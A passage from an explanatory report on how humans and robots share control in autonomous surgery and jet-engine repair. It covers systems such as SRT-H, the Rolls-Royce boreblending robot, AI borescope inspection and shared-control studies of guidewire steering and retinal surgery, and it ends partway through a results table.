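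In the system Khanna and colleagues describe, one robot arm held a suturing tool and the other held a pair of cameras. A neural network used the camera picture and near-infrared markers on the tissue to find where the stitches should go and to follow the tissue as it moved. The software offered stitching plans, and the surgeon chose one, changed it if she wished, and had the robot carry it out. The robot timed its movements to the animal's breathing and used a force sensor to keep the thread at a suitable tension. The results were comparable to those of manual keyhole surgery.

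STAR therefore showed that a surgeon can delegate a row of stitches in living, moving tissue and still choose the plan. But the robot needed a good deal of preparation. Somebody had to put markers on the bowel, and *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that engineers wrote the robot's sequence of actions by hand. Such a sequence covers only the situations the engineers anticipated. The experiments tested only the join, one part of a bowel operation, and involved no human patients.

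### SRT-H: one layer picks the step, another moves the tools

Axel Krieger, who led the work on STAR, also worked on a project that replaced the handwritten sequence with learning. In *SRT-H* (*Science Robotics*, July 2025), Kim, Chen and colleagues trained a da Vinci research robot to imitate people removing gallbladders. SRT-H stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, and a transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models.

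SRT-H learned only part of the operation. *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2024) lists 11 steps in a robotic gallbladder removal. The surgeon exposes the area, pulls back the neck of the gallbladder, opens the membrane around it, frees the duct and the artery, clips both, cuts them, detaches the gallbladder from the liver and takes it out in a bag. SRT-H did the clipping and cutting, three of the 11 steps. Its developers split this phase into 17 tasks, such as grabbing the gallbladder or placing the second clip on the left tube.

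The system has two layers. Every three seconds, the upper layer looks at the five most recent pictures from the endoscope, the camera inside the body, and produces three things:

- an instruction in words for the next task
- a yes-or-no signal for whether the robot needs to correct itself
- a correction in words, such as "move the right gripper away from me"

If the signal is "yes", the lower layer receives the correction; otherwise it receives the task. It combines that instruction with pictures from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about the next two seconds of movement. In the terms used so far, the upper layer is a planning system that works one step at a time.

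Both layers learned from recordings. *ImitateCholec*, which describes the training data, reports more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig specimens. In some, the person at the controls began by deliberately missing a grasp or misaligning the grippers, then showed how to recover.

Recovery matters because mistakes accumulate over a long procedure. If each of the 17 tasks went right 97% of the time and the robot could never repair an error, it would finish the whole phase only about 60% of the time (0.97^17 ≈ 0.60). In one recovery shown on the website for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once and the upper layer redirects it to one.

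The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data, without human correction. The upper layer selected the right next task 97% of the time and correctly determined whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It was less accurate at choosing the correction, selecting the right one of 18 kinds of movement 70% of the time. The robot could still complete the tasks after some wrong corrections, presumably because the upper layer reassessed the situation three seconds later.

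Eight specimens is a very small sample. A robot that failed on three specimens in ten would have about a 6% chance of succeeding on eight in a row. SRT-H also took nearly 41% longer than an expert surgeon, although it moved the instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance. For that comparison, the engineers altered the instruments to make the usual motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same tissue.

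A surgeon can also correct SRT-H by speech. The lower layer already takes its instructions in words, so she can say "move the left gripper closer to me" and the robot will follow her instruction instead of the upper layer's. This is a lighter intervention than a handover because she changes what the robot does next without taking over the instruments. Nobody intervened in the eight trials, so they did not test how quickly a surgeon would notice a mistake or whether a spoken correction would reach the robot in time. A correction that takes three seconds may be soon enough for a misplaced gripper but could be far too late for a blade.

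SRT-H decided more for itself than STAR did, since it chose the order of its steps and detected some of its errors. It still paused for someone to load clips and change tools, which a nurse does in an ordinary operation. Someone also has to find and free the duct and artery before the clipping starts, and the experiment did not test whether a robot could do that.

The test also did not use a living body, so the organs did not bleed or move with breathing. In a separate demonstration, the team used red dye to imitate blood. The robot coped with the unfamiliar colour, but the dye did not keep flowing over the target as blood does. ZME Science adds that the wrist cameras were too bulky to fit through the ports used in keyhole surgery.

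### Live animals in 2026

Several teams have since moved to live animals, and some headlines have claimed more than the experiments showed. The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* reports a test that Shanghai MicroPort MedBot ran in December 2025 and announced in January. Its Toumai robot clamped and cut the bile duct of a 30 kg pig. It completed 88% of the procedure at the first attempt and corrected itself to finish the rest. Surgeons supervised throughout and could have stepped in at any time.

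MedBot called the Toumai test the first autonomous procedure by a surgical robot. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a procedure, since STAR had already stitched intestine in live pigs, and a system from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) had clipped blood vessels and held back tissue in a live animal. The test does suggest that, in a body that breathes and bleeds, a robot can do the kind of clipping and cutting that SRT-H did. But the test involved only one pig, and MedBot itself warned against drawing conclusions about safety in people. The system had no approval for autonomous surgery on humans and had not entered human trials.

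Surgeons delegated no decisions to the robots in the humanoid operations of July 2026. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) explains that surgeons controlled the robots remotely. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes two gallbladder removals in live pigs. In one, a human surgeon assisted a humanoid robot, and in the other, two humanoids worked side by side. Surgeons teleoperated the robots in both operations, as they do with the da Vinci. The operations took much longer than they would have with a specialised surgical robot, partly because the team had to recalibrate the humanoids several times. The experiment tested whether a cheaper, general-purpose body could hold the instruments.

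Yee and colleagues describe delegation in a live animal in much more detail. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They used these recordings to train a diffusion model, the kind of generative model described earlier, to control two robot arms. They then tested the model on four other rabbits, using an instrument that cuts with electric current.

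The surgeon placed the instruments, handed control to the robot and could take it back at any time. She also pressed a key to tell the robot which of four phases it was in: approaching with the grasper, lifting the appendix, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. In three of the four rabbits, the robot went from the first approach to the cut in 15 to 34 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position, and the safety software stopped it before the learned model could act. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

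The engineers had meant the software to recognise the phases itself, but with the endoscope used on the live rabbits, it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In earlier simulations, the robot lifted the appendix, reached the right place and closed its jaws on the tissue in 81% of attempts when it was given the correct phase. It succeeded in only 25% when software trained on video of the demonstrations supplied the phase.

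The surgeon therefore did much of the work that SRT-H's upper layer did automatically. That may be a sensible division of work for now. A surgeon can recognise the stage of an operation at a glance and enter it with a keypress, while a robot that misjudges the stage may perform a good movement at the wrong time. Yee and colleagues also limited the consequences of a mistaken cut. The current could flow only if the robot requested it twice in a row, the jaws were closed and other conditions were met. The operator controlled one of the safeguards.

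Three successes on one day are weak evidence. The robot made only one attempt on each rabbit, and the appendixes were presumably healthy, whereas a surgeon usually removes one because it is inflamed. The robot also had no serious bleeding to deal with.

*Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) describes a robot that treats minor injuries of the spleen, using one instrument to suck away blood and another to seal the wound with heat. Software marks the injury in the camera picture, and the robot then treats it under supervision. The software that tracked the instruments was slow, so the robot had to move slowly, and the engineers could not properly assess the robot while blood kept flowing. The software also misjudged when an instrument was touching tissue. It had learned mostly from people who approached from the side, while the robot more often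 approached from above.

Surgeons have yet to try this kind of learned autonomy on patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in humans. The robots that already cut human tissue by themselves, such as the TSolution One and the AquaBeam, follow a plan or stay within limits that a surgeon has approved. If a robot instead chose each step during the operation, the surgeon would have to approve its decisions before seeing them.

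## How do technicians and robots share the repair of a jet engine?

In engine repair, as in surgery, the robots that work most independently follow a plan that a person has approved. Technicians make some repairs while the engine is still on the wing, reaching inside through small holes much as a keyhole surgeon does. For other repairs, they take the engine apart in a workshop and work on one piece at a time. Robots are used more routinely in the workshop than on the wing.

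### Damage, access and cost

A bird or grit from the runway can dent the compressor blades. Behind the compressor, the heat-resistant layer on the combustion chamber walls, called a thermal barrier coating, can flake off. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Modelling and Validation of a Novel Extra Slender Continuum Robot*, explain that the bare metal then oxidises and weakens. They do not consider this critical to safety, but it can lead to costly inspections or force an airline to remove the engine early. Further back, the turbine blades work at more than 1,600°C, according to Rolls-Royce's *Intelligent borescope method*.

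Technicians look for damage by putting a borescope, a long, thin camera like a medical endoscope, through an inspection hole. If a compressor blade has a bad dent, the airline can have the engine removed or have a specialist grind the dent smooth through the hole. Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers reports that the grinding can take three or four hours. Taking an engine out of service costs Rolls-Royce a six-figure sum, because the company now sells airlines running time instead of engines.

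Waiting for the specialist can take much longer than the repair. Rolls-Royce sends its specialists from hubs such as Derby and Singapore, and getting a visa or a permit to enter the secure part of an airport can delay them. The company can't easily train many more. The Engineer, a trade magazine, reported in 2018 that each specialist must complete a set number of repairs a year to keep a licence. With robots stationed around the world, one specialist could repair engines in São Paulo and Singapore on the same day.

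### The boreblending robot, step by step

Rolls-Royce and the University of Nottingham developed their remote boreblending robot between 2014 and 2017. Alatorre and colleagues describe a seven-step method.

1. A ground crew bolts the robot to the inspection hole and attaches a motor that can turn the engine's shaft. The bolts have a different spacing and angle at each hole, so the crew cannot fit the robot to the wrong one.
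2. The distant specialist turns the shaft until the damaged blade comes into view, then has the robot's stereo camera make a 3D scan.
3. The specialist marks the dent on the scan and sets the size and shape of the cut.
4. The specialist's computer works out a path for the grinding tool and sends it over the internet.
5. The computer at the engine divides the path into steps of a hundredth of a millimetre, calculates how far to pull each cable in the robot's tip, and starts grinding.
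6. Partway through, the specialist pauses the work and takes another scan. Laying the new pictures over the old ones shows whether the blade has moved. The specialist can then correct the path or change how deeply each pass cuts.
7. The robot measures the finished cut, and the specialist either approves it or orders more work.

The robot reaches the blade through a tube 8.5 mm wide. In the engine the team chose, the tip had 21.5 to 26.7 mm of space to bend towards the blade. The grinding tool is 1.8 mm across and spins at more than 250,000 revolutions a minute, but it presses on the metal with no more than 1.5 N, about the weight of 150 grams, and tends to stall at around 1.3 N. Stalling this easily probably makes the robot safer, since a tool on a bad path is more likely to stop than to gouge the blade.

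### Why delay forced this division

Alatorre and colleagues measured the delay between two computers in Britain, one on fibre and the other on a 3G mobile network. A message took 74 milliseconds to go there and back. Feedback on an operator's action took 968 milliseconds, because each action set off a chain of automatic exchanges between the computers, and their delays added up. The team expected longer delays over greater distances.

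The repair is so shallow that this delay rules out steering by hand. In the team's laboratory test, the robot made thirty passes over each blade and removed at most 0.032 mm per pass, so the whole cut was less than 1 mm deep. If a technician steered the grinder directly and it moved into the metal at 1 mm per second, it would reach the full depth of the repair at about the moment the technician saw it touch the blade. A da Vinci surgeon can steer by hand because a direct cable connects the console to the robot.

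Alatorre and colleagues argue that when the robot is sent a finished path, a delay in the connection, however long, does not affect its performance. This is true of the cutting, but delay still affects supervision. The specialist listens to the grinder through a microphone and can recognise a worn tool or a stall by its sound, but the sound arrives late and an order to stop takes time to reach the robot.

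The computer at the engine must therefore handle anything urgent, such as a collision, a broken cable or a lost connection. If the connection drops, it records where it stopped so that the specialist can choose whether to continue once the connection returns.

The computer at the engine does not check whether a blade has shifted slightly, so the resulting error lasts until the specialist orders another scan. To limit the effect of such errors, the team sends the work in parts. In *Far-flung robotic repair*, Dragos Axinte, who leads the Nottingham group, told Hill that the robot receives packages of commands at intervals, with measurements in between.

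### Eleven blades and one engine

For the laboratory test, the engineers made similar dents in the front edges of eleven compressor blades and mounted the blades in a model of part of an engine. After the robot repaired the blades, they scanned each one and compared the cut with the intended curve. The median error was 0.064 mm. The scanner was accurate only to about 0.05 mm, so it may have caused some of that error.

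The result shows that the robot can repeat a cut consistently, even though a person picks the points on each scan. It is weaker evidence that the cut is in the right place, because the engineers used a method that shifts two shapes until they fit as closely as possible, which can hide an error in position. They also did not have a specialist repair similar blades with hand tools, so the test cannot show whether the robot is better or worse than the method it would replace.

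The team then repaired a dented blade in a complete engine, with the specialist's computer on Wi-Fi and the computer at the engine on 3G. A trained professional inspected the cut and judged that its shape, size and finish met aerospace standards. This was probably the demonstration on a Trent XWB engine in Derby that the University of Nottingham's *Robotics for In-situ Repair* dates to January 2018. James Kell of Rolls-Royce told The Engineer that the engine had been used for flight tests, so it did not have to go into passenger service after the repair.

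### From boreblending to snake robots

In July 2018 Kell expected the robot to enter production within a year or two, according to FlightGlobal. Axinte was more cautious, and in 2019 thought such robots would become common in five to seven years, or between 2024 and 2026. Progress has been slower than Kell expected. In The Engineer's *C2I 2022* (2022), Andy Norton of Rolls-Royce still described conventional boreblending tools as the successful existing method, and expected newer robots to begin with inspections. On an undated page, the University of Nottingham credits its robots with improving Rolls-Royce's operations but doesn't say how many engines they have repaired.

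Kell told IMechE that one of the miniature tools developed for the robots went into an engine within six months and saved the company half a million dollars. Before the complete robot could be used, regulators would have to approve the repair method, and Rolls-Royce had not yet decided who would sign off a repair done from another country.

The boreblending robot can reach only blades close to an inspection hole. The same group has built snake robots, also called continuum robots, which bend along their length to reach deeper. The FLARE project uses two of them to repair the coating in the combustion chamber. One inspects the damage and removes the old surface, and the other sprays on a temporary patch so that the aircraft can fly until the coating is permanently repaired.

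The arm that Wang, Dong and colleagues built for FLARE is 715 mm long and 12.7 mm thick, with thirteen sections. Nobody could control so many joints one by one. David Palmer, who worked on a related Nottingham robot with 25 independent movements, told IMechE that a person would need to turn 25 knobs at the same time. On the FLARE arm, the person chooses the route by steering only the tip, and software makes the rest of the body follow. Once the arm is in place, the ten body sections lock and the three tip sections do the work.

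Rolls-Royce's *Meet the robots* reports that engineers first put the FLARE snakes into a real engine in the laboratory in 2019. Aerospace Testing International's *Site visit* later reported that the team had successfully demonstrated the robot on the combustion chamber of a Trent 900 and deployed it on a Trent 1000. Rolls-Royce had given the university a Trent 1000 for research, so "deployed" may not mean that the robot repaired an airline's engine. One of the researchers estimated that repairing the coating with the engine still on the wing could reduce a day's work to a couple of hours.

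A long, flexible arm is hard to hold steady. *Development of a Continuum Robot with inflatable Stiffness-adjustable Elements for In-situ Repair* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a snake-like arm that inflates inside the engine to brace itself. The team used it to repair a coating, and their model predicted the arm's position under load with an error below 1.14 mm. That may be good enough for spraying a patch, but 1.14 mm is more than the depth of the cuts in the boreblending test.

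### Workshops in 2026

In a workshop, the blades are loose, so the robot doesn't have to reach them through a hole. At GE Aerospace's repair site in Singapore, technician Suresh Sinnaiyan has spent more than ten years reshaping compressor blades from the CFM56, a widely used airliner engine. He guides each blade across a sanding belt by eye and feel until it is within a few thousandths of an inch of the right shape (a thousandth of an inch is about 0.025 mm), which is roughly as precise as the boreblending robot's work. Hepher and Singh reported for Reuters in February 2026 that he was teaching a robot to do the job, which people had until then done entirely by hand.

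GE hopes to repair 33% more parts in Singapore without expanding the site, and to depend less on scarce specialists. GE Aerospace (2026) plans to spend up to $300 million there between 2025 and 2029, partly on automated repair and AI inspection. Hepher and Singh mention approved procedures and strict quality controls, but don't say whether a person or a machine approves the finished blade.

Another Singapore workshop, SAESL, a joint venture between SIA Engineering and Rolls-Royce, is working on repairs that add material. According to The Business Times' *SIA Engineering, Rolls-Royce JV SAESL to offer 30 work-study places from 2027* (2026), software can compare a 3D model of a worn part with the part's original shape and plan the repair path. The software does more of this job than in boreblending, where a person marks the damage and chooses the cut, because the original shape largely determines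 the repair. Someone must still decide whether the part is worth repairing. SAESL's chief executive describes the new technology as helping staff, not replacing them.

GE's scanning robots have a more clearly defined role, which is to find and measure damage on a turbine disk, the heavy wheel that holds the turbine blades. Two robot arms move optical scanners over the disk, and the system records its serial number and gives a numerical value to every dent, crack or patch of corrosion it finds. *Dance of the White Light Robots* (Norris, 2026) reports that GE first used the system in a repair shop in the fall of 2024. The inspector can do another job during the scan, then reviews the results on a screen and decides whether to accept, repair or reject the disk. Before the robots, inspectors spent eight to twelve hours a day looking at parts with a flashlight and a mirror.

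*We Spy With Our Little Eyes*, an earlier GE article (Norris, 2024), states that inspection will always be too important to hand over completely to machines. But GE also hopes to use the digital map of each part to program later steps, including blending. A robot's repair would then start from the inspector's decision, as it starts from the specialist's marks in boreblending.

AI is also used to inspect engines on the wing. RTX (2026), which owns the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, announced in July that it was buying Aiir Innovations, an Amsterdam company whose software searches borescope video for damage. Pratt & Whitney has used the software on its V2500 engine and completed trials on two others, the GTF and the F135. RTX says the software assists inspectors and learns from their feedback. That feedback could also pass on the inspectors' errors, especially if they and the software miss the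 same defect.

GE and the inspection company Waygate Technologies have added AI to a borescope to highlight possible defects in the compressor. In April 2026, GE Aerospace (2026) added on-screen guides for another of its engines, the GEnx, which show the inspector how to line up each view of the turbine blades. GE Aerospace's Blade Inspection Tool photographs and counts the blades as they turn past its camera. Rolls-Royce uses AI to help judge wear on turbine blades, partly because overcautious decisions can send engines for unnecessary maintenance.

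| System | What the machine does | Who decides whether to repair, scrap or pass the part |
|---|---|---|
| GE blade-reshaping robot, Singapore | Learns to reshape loose compressor blades | Not stated in the Reuters report |
| GE scanning robots | Scan turbine disks and record damage | Inspector |
| GE Blade Inspection Tool | Photographs and counts turbine blades | Technician |
| GE and Waygate borescope | Highlights possible defects and guides the view | Inspector |
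| Pratt & Whitney borescope software | Finds and classifies damage in video | Apparently the inspector, whom the software "assists" |
| Rolls-Royce Intelligent Borescope Method | Analyses wear in pictures of turbine blades | AI aids the decision; the company does not specify who makes it |

### How often do inspectors and software get it wrong?

The companies publish little that would help an inspector decide how far to rely on these systems. Pratt & Whitney's announcement contains no error rates. Alhart (2024), in *GE Aerospace, Waygate Technologies to Deliver new AI-assisted Commercial Jet Engine Borescope*, reports that the borescope's recall, the share of real defects it finds, rose by 33.6% compared with an older version. If that increase is relative, an inspector would want to know whether recall rose from, say, 30% to 40% or from 60% to 80%.

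An independent study, *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (2022), tested 50 people who worked in engine maintenance, using compressor blades from the V2500 engine. They judged blades correctly 84.0% of the time when they could hold them, 76.2% of the time from photographs and 63.8% of the time from borescope pictures. The researchers chose many borderline defects, so these rates are probably lower than in everyday work. The three tests also used different sets of blades, but the results suggest that an inspector who works only from a screen loses useful information, including the feel of the blade.

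In the same study, people did better than AI software on both kinds of picture. A 3D scanner did better than people at inspecting real blades, although it took much longer and would not be practical through a borescope hole. The AI was a commercial prototype, and software has improved a lot since 2022, so its result may be more out of date than the scanner's.

More recent software still detects defects less accurately when the lighting or viewpoint changes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation*, trained seven detection programs on pictures of engine blades. On pictures taken under the same conditions as the training pictures, the programs scored between 87 and 92 out of 100 on a standard measure that combines finding real defects with avoiding false alarms. Their scores fell by 14 to 22 points when the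 lighting changed and by 9 to 18 points when the viewpoint changed.

The team also built a program that adjusts to new conditions as it works, and reported a 13.7% improvement under changed lighting. The pictures were taken to inspect blades during manufacture. Lighting and viewpoint may vary even more inside an assembled engine, where a borescope carries its own light through a dark space full of shiny curved metal.

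### How an engine differs from a patient

Kell told IMechE that his specialists have an advantage over surgeons because Rolls-Royce designed the engine. The boreblending robot can use stored safe routes to the blade, and the specialist can watch a simulation of the robot inside the engine from angles no camera could reach. A surgeon may have a good scan of the patient but has no design drawing to work from.

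The manufacturer could leave guiding the robot to software because it had the engine's drawings, which other groups usually lack. *Design and Control of an Ultra-Slender Push-Pull Multisection Continuum Manipulator* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a snake robot built in Beijing to inspect many types of engine. The team couldn't get detailed knowledge of each interior in advance, so the software could not plan a route and a person controlled the robot throughout.

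An engine also stays almost still during the repair. A blade may shift slightly, but a new scan can correct for that, and the rest of the blade keeps its shape as the tool cuts. Soft tissue moves with every breath and changes shape when an instrument pulls or cuts it, so a scan may be out of date within seconds. Bone is more like metal, which helps explain why robots such as ROBODOC can work much as the boreblending robot does.

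The greatest difference between engine repair and surgery may be what happens when the robot stops. If the boreblending robot loses its connection, it can pull back and wait while the specialist thinks. Waiting is expensive for Rolls-Royce, with downtime penalties that can reach six figures a day, according to The Engineer, but the dent doesn't get worse. If a surgical robot holding a torn artery let go and withdrew, it could cause the bleeding it was meant to prevent. Holding still might be safer, but not if the patient were bleeding somewhere else. A surgical robot therefore needs a different safe response for each stage of the operation, and someone close by who can take over quickly.

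The result is also easier to check in an engine. A technician can measure the finished cut against the intended curve within minutes, whereas a join in the bowel may look sound when the surgeon inspects the stitches but leak days later. Technicians could therefore learn much faster than surgeons when they can depend on their robot.

Remote surgery can still use the division of work that delay made necessary for the engine robot. Over a slow connection, a surgeon could approve a plan for cutting bone while a computer beside the patient controlled the tool and monitored for faults. On soft tissue, this would work only for short steps, such as a single stitch, before the surgeon needed to look again. As in engine repair, cutting a little and then measuring would limit the damage an unnoticed error can do. Surgical robots could also copy the inspection hole's bolt pattern, which prevents a mistake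 without relying on anyone's attention.

Engine repair can still learn from surgery about how to test shared control. Alatorre and colleagues tried only one way of dividing control and did not report the specialist's workload or trust in the robot. They had good reason to rule out steering by hand over the internet, because of the delay. That reason would not apply to a technician standing beside the engine, who might do better with a guiding force or with control of some of the tool's movements.

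## Which division of control works best when surgeons compare them?

Doctors have tried several divisions of control on the same task, but engine repair seems to have no published equivalent of these experiments. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues, King's College London, November 2026), the most wide-ranging of these studies, compared eight ways of steering a wire through a model of a patient's arteries, from a clinician holding the wire to an AI working alone. Clinicians did best by hand, and no arrangement that used AI clearly beat ordinary teleoperation.

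### Steering a wire towards the brain

Some strokes happen when a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. To remove the clot, a doctor can first thread a guidewire, a thin flexible wire, from the groin up through the aorta and the neck. She can only push, pull or turn the outer end, and she watches the tip on live X-ray. The UK had just 123 specialists in this work in 2025, and patients lose brain tissue while they wait. A robot could let a specialist treat someone in another town, and AI might help steer the wire.

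Ten of the 13 participants were specialists in treating the brain's blood vessels. The others were a trainee in general interventional radiology and two medical students. They worked on a phantom that the team 3D-printed from one patient's scans, and had four minutes to get the wire from the top of the aorta to one of two arteries in the neck. The route was about 425 mm long and included a fork where the wire tends to slip into the artery that supplies the right arm.

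The AI learned by trial and error in a simulation, and the team then connected it to the real robot without further training. It received the positions of three points near the tip of the wire, the position of the target, and a record of recent positions and its last movement, but no map of the vessels.

The eight arrangements divided the work as follows:

- **By hand:** the clinician stood beside the phantom and moved the wire herself.
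- **Teleoperation:** she sat in a shielded control room and moved a hand control, which the robot copied.
- **AI advice:** she teleoperated the robot while a display beside the X-ray picture showed which way, and how fast, the AI would turn and push the wire.
- **AI advance:** she turned the wire and the AI pushed or pulled it.
- **AI rotation:** the AI turned the wire and she pushed or pulled it.
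- **Delegation over a fixed stretch:** the AI made both movements from the top of the aorta past the awkward fork, and she did the rest.
- **Delegation at the operator's choice:** the AI made both movements for as long as she held down a red button.
- **AI alone:** nobody intervened.

| Arrangement | Runs that reached the target | Median time of successful runs | Median usability score (0–100) | Clinicians who ranked it first / last, out of 11 |
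|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100% | 29.5 s | Not rated | 8 / 0 |
| Teleoperation | 95% | 64.4 s | 75.0 | 0 / 0 |
| AI advice | Between 92% and 97% | Under 85 s | 57.5 | 1 / 4 |
| AI advance | 38% | Under 85 s | 50.0 | 0 / 6 |
| AI rotation | Between 92% and 97% | 85.2 s | 72.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Delegation, fixed stretch | 92% | 72.2 s (both kinds of delegation) | 77.5 (both kinds) | 2 / 1 (both kinds) |
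| Delegation, operator's choice | 97% | As above | As above | As above |
| AI alone, on the phantom | 23% | 59.5 s | Not rated | Not ranked |
| AI alone, in simulation | 81% | Not compared | Not rated | Not ranked |

The comparison probably makes working by hand look slightly better than it is, because everyone did the manual runs last, when they had already practised on the same model in 24 runs with the robot. The clinicians also complained that the robot responded late, especially when turning the wire, and that they could no longer feel the wire properly. A better robot might close some of the gap. Working by hand also requires the specialist to be in the same room as the patient and the X-ray machine, so it doesn't help a hospital that has no specialist.

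The AI's median time of 59.5 seconds looks good because it leaves out every run that failed. The AI failed in 77% of its 200 runs on the phantom, so the median result across all of them would be a failure to arrive. The time for AI advance also leaves out failed runs. None of the other robotic arrangements differed significantly from teleoperation in speed.

Differences in workload were less certain than the differences in success shown in the table. On a five-point scale, AI advance had the highest average ratings for effort (3.7) and frustration (3.0), and the two kinds of delegation had the lowest workload overall. But once the team corrected for the number of comparisons, no two arrangements differed significantly.

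The fall from 81% in simulation to 23% on the phantom is a reason to be cautious about simulated results in general. Fischer and colleagues suspect that small errors in tracking and control added up over the long route. When working alone, the AI also failed every run in which it entered a wrong branch, whereas a clinician typically entered one wrong branch per teleoperated run and still reached the target.

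### Why the AI could turn the wire but not push it

AI advance, in which the AI pushed the wire forward and the clinician turned it, failed most of the time. AI rotation, which swapped those roles, rarely failed. Turning the wire points its tip at a branch, and pushing it forward sends it into that branch. When the AI did the turning, the clinician could slow down or stop before a fork and wait to push until the tip pointed the right way. Several clinicians thought the AI was better at turning the wire than they were.

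When the AI pushed the wire, it could move it forward before the clinician had finished turning it. In the failed runs, the AI trapped the wire in the wrong branch. The clinicians could not anticipate its next push, and the AI did not account for what they were trying to do. It had learned to make both movements itself, so it presumably timed each push to suit its own turns.

The result suggests that when control is divided by direction, the robot should make the adjustment that a person can wait for, and the person should make the movement that is hard to undo. The pedicle-screw robot follows this rule when it restrains sideways movement while the surgeon pushes the drill. Boreblending cannot follow it because of the internet delay. Waiting also slows the work, which may be why AI rotation had the longest median time.

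One simulated experiment suggests the opposite. In *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025) describe a task in which a person and an AI shared the instruments. The pairs succeeded every time and had fewer collisions when the person held the tissue and the AI controlled the cutting tool, even though cutting is surely harder to undo than holding. People found the cutting tool about twice as demanding to control as the gripper. This AI had learned alongside simulated partners, while the King's College AI had only worked alone. Practice with a partner might have made the King's College AI better at pushing the wire, so the rule may apply mainly to AI without such practice.

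### Why clinicians disliked the advice

Four of the 11 clinicians ranked advice last, although it left them in full control. The arrows on the display showed only the AI's next small movement. The AI often pushes, pulls and turns the wire several times to position the tip before moving it forward, so the arrows changed quickly and gave little idea of where they were leading. Clinicians had to read them while watching the X-ray and steering, and they complained of a delay.

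Several clinicians apparently tried the advice and then followed it less. The high success rate for this arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good, since a clinician who ignored it was just teleoperating the robot. Opinions varied widely, with one clinician ranking advice first and usability scores ranging from 17.5 to 92.5. Fischer and colleagues suggest showing the general direction at the tip of the wire on the X-ray image, or conveying it as a gentle force on the hand control.

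### How much did the AI contribute?

Working alone, the AI reached the target in 23% of runs, but several arrangements that included the same AI succeeded in 92% to 97%. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of sharing control may be that it makes an imperfect AI clinically usable. They add that sharing could be a lasting arrangement rather than a stage on the way to full autonomy.

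However, the participants reached the target in 95% of runs with the same robot and no AI. A clinician who seldom pressed the red button would also score about 95%, as would one who pressed it often and then corrected the AI's mistakes. The jump from 23% to 97% may therefore mostly reflect the clinicians' skill.

The difference between teleoperation (95%) and delegation at the operator's choice (97%) is not evidence of a benefit either. If the team divided the delegated runs evenly, each kind of delegation had 39 runs, and 97% means that one of them failed or ran out of time. At the teleoperation rate, we would expect two. An experiment would need roughly 1,500 runs of each arrangement to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

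The clinicians used the button to switch the AI on most often at the start, in the aorta, and sometimes near the awkward fork after failing to get past it themselves. They tended to switch it off when it chose the wrong branch. Fischer and colleagues interpret this as opportunistic use, in which clinicians handed over control when the AI seemed likely to help and took it back when it became unreliable. Their maps show where clinicians pressed and released the button, but not how much of the route the AI covered, so it is unclear how much the AI contributed.

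Two other arrangements are more revealing because the clinician had to use the AI. With delegation over a fixed stretch, the AI had to handle the awkward fork. The success rate was 92%, but this arrangement had the highest error counts, and in one run the AI pulled the wire out of view. With AI rotation, the AI did all the turning, and almost every run succeeded. The AI must have helped a good deal, because the clinician had no other way to aim the wire.

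The study therefore supports a modest version of the authors' reading. A clinician can work with an AI that fails three times out of four on its own and still do about as well as she would without it. There is no good evidence that she does better with it. The AI may save her some effort, but the saving was too small or too variable to confirm. Fischer and colleagues state that no AI arrangement outperformed teleoperation.

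Beginners might gain more, and the shortage of specialists makes them an obvious group to test, but the study included only two medical students. A follow-up could recruit more beginners and record what share of each route the AI covered.

The results also come from one patient's anatomy and a small group of participants, although it included almost a tenth of the UK's specialists. The phantom had no blood flow, its walls did not flex like an artery's, and success meant only that the wire reached the target. In patients, the procedure tears a hole in a vessel about 1% of the time and sends pieces of clot further into the brain about 9% of the time. A division of control that reached the target slightly less often could still be better if it caused less of this harm.

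### Eye surgery: a robot that holds the light

Hand tremor of about a tenth of a millimetre often limits what retinal surgeons can do. They hold an instrument in one hand and a light in the other. In *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model*, Marinho, Koyama and colleagues (2025) asked six surgeons with more than ten years' experience to touch five marked points at the back of a model eye with a needle.

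Each surgeon did the task with a robot in two ways and by hand, with the manual trials again coming last. In ordinary teleoperation, the surgeon controlled both the needle and the light. In shared autonomy, the surgeon controlled the needle and the robot controlled the light, moving it only when the needle's tip would otherwise be too far away or outside the beam. The team also tested the robot alone in a separate experiment.

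| Median result | By hand | Teleoperation | Robot moves the light | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target | 0.20 mm | 0.10 mm | 0.10 mm | 0.06 mm |
| Average force on the retina | 25 mN | 61 mN | 38 mN | 49 mN |
| Time for five points | 46 s | 72 s | 75 s | 257 s |
| Workload (0–20) | 12.4 | 12.0 | 11.5 | Not applicable |

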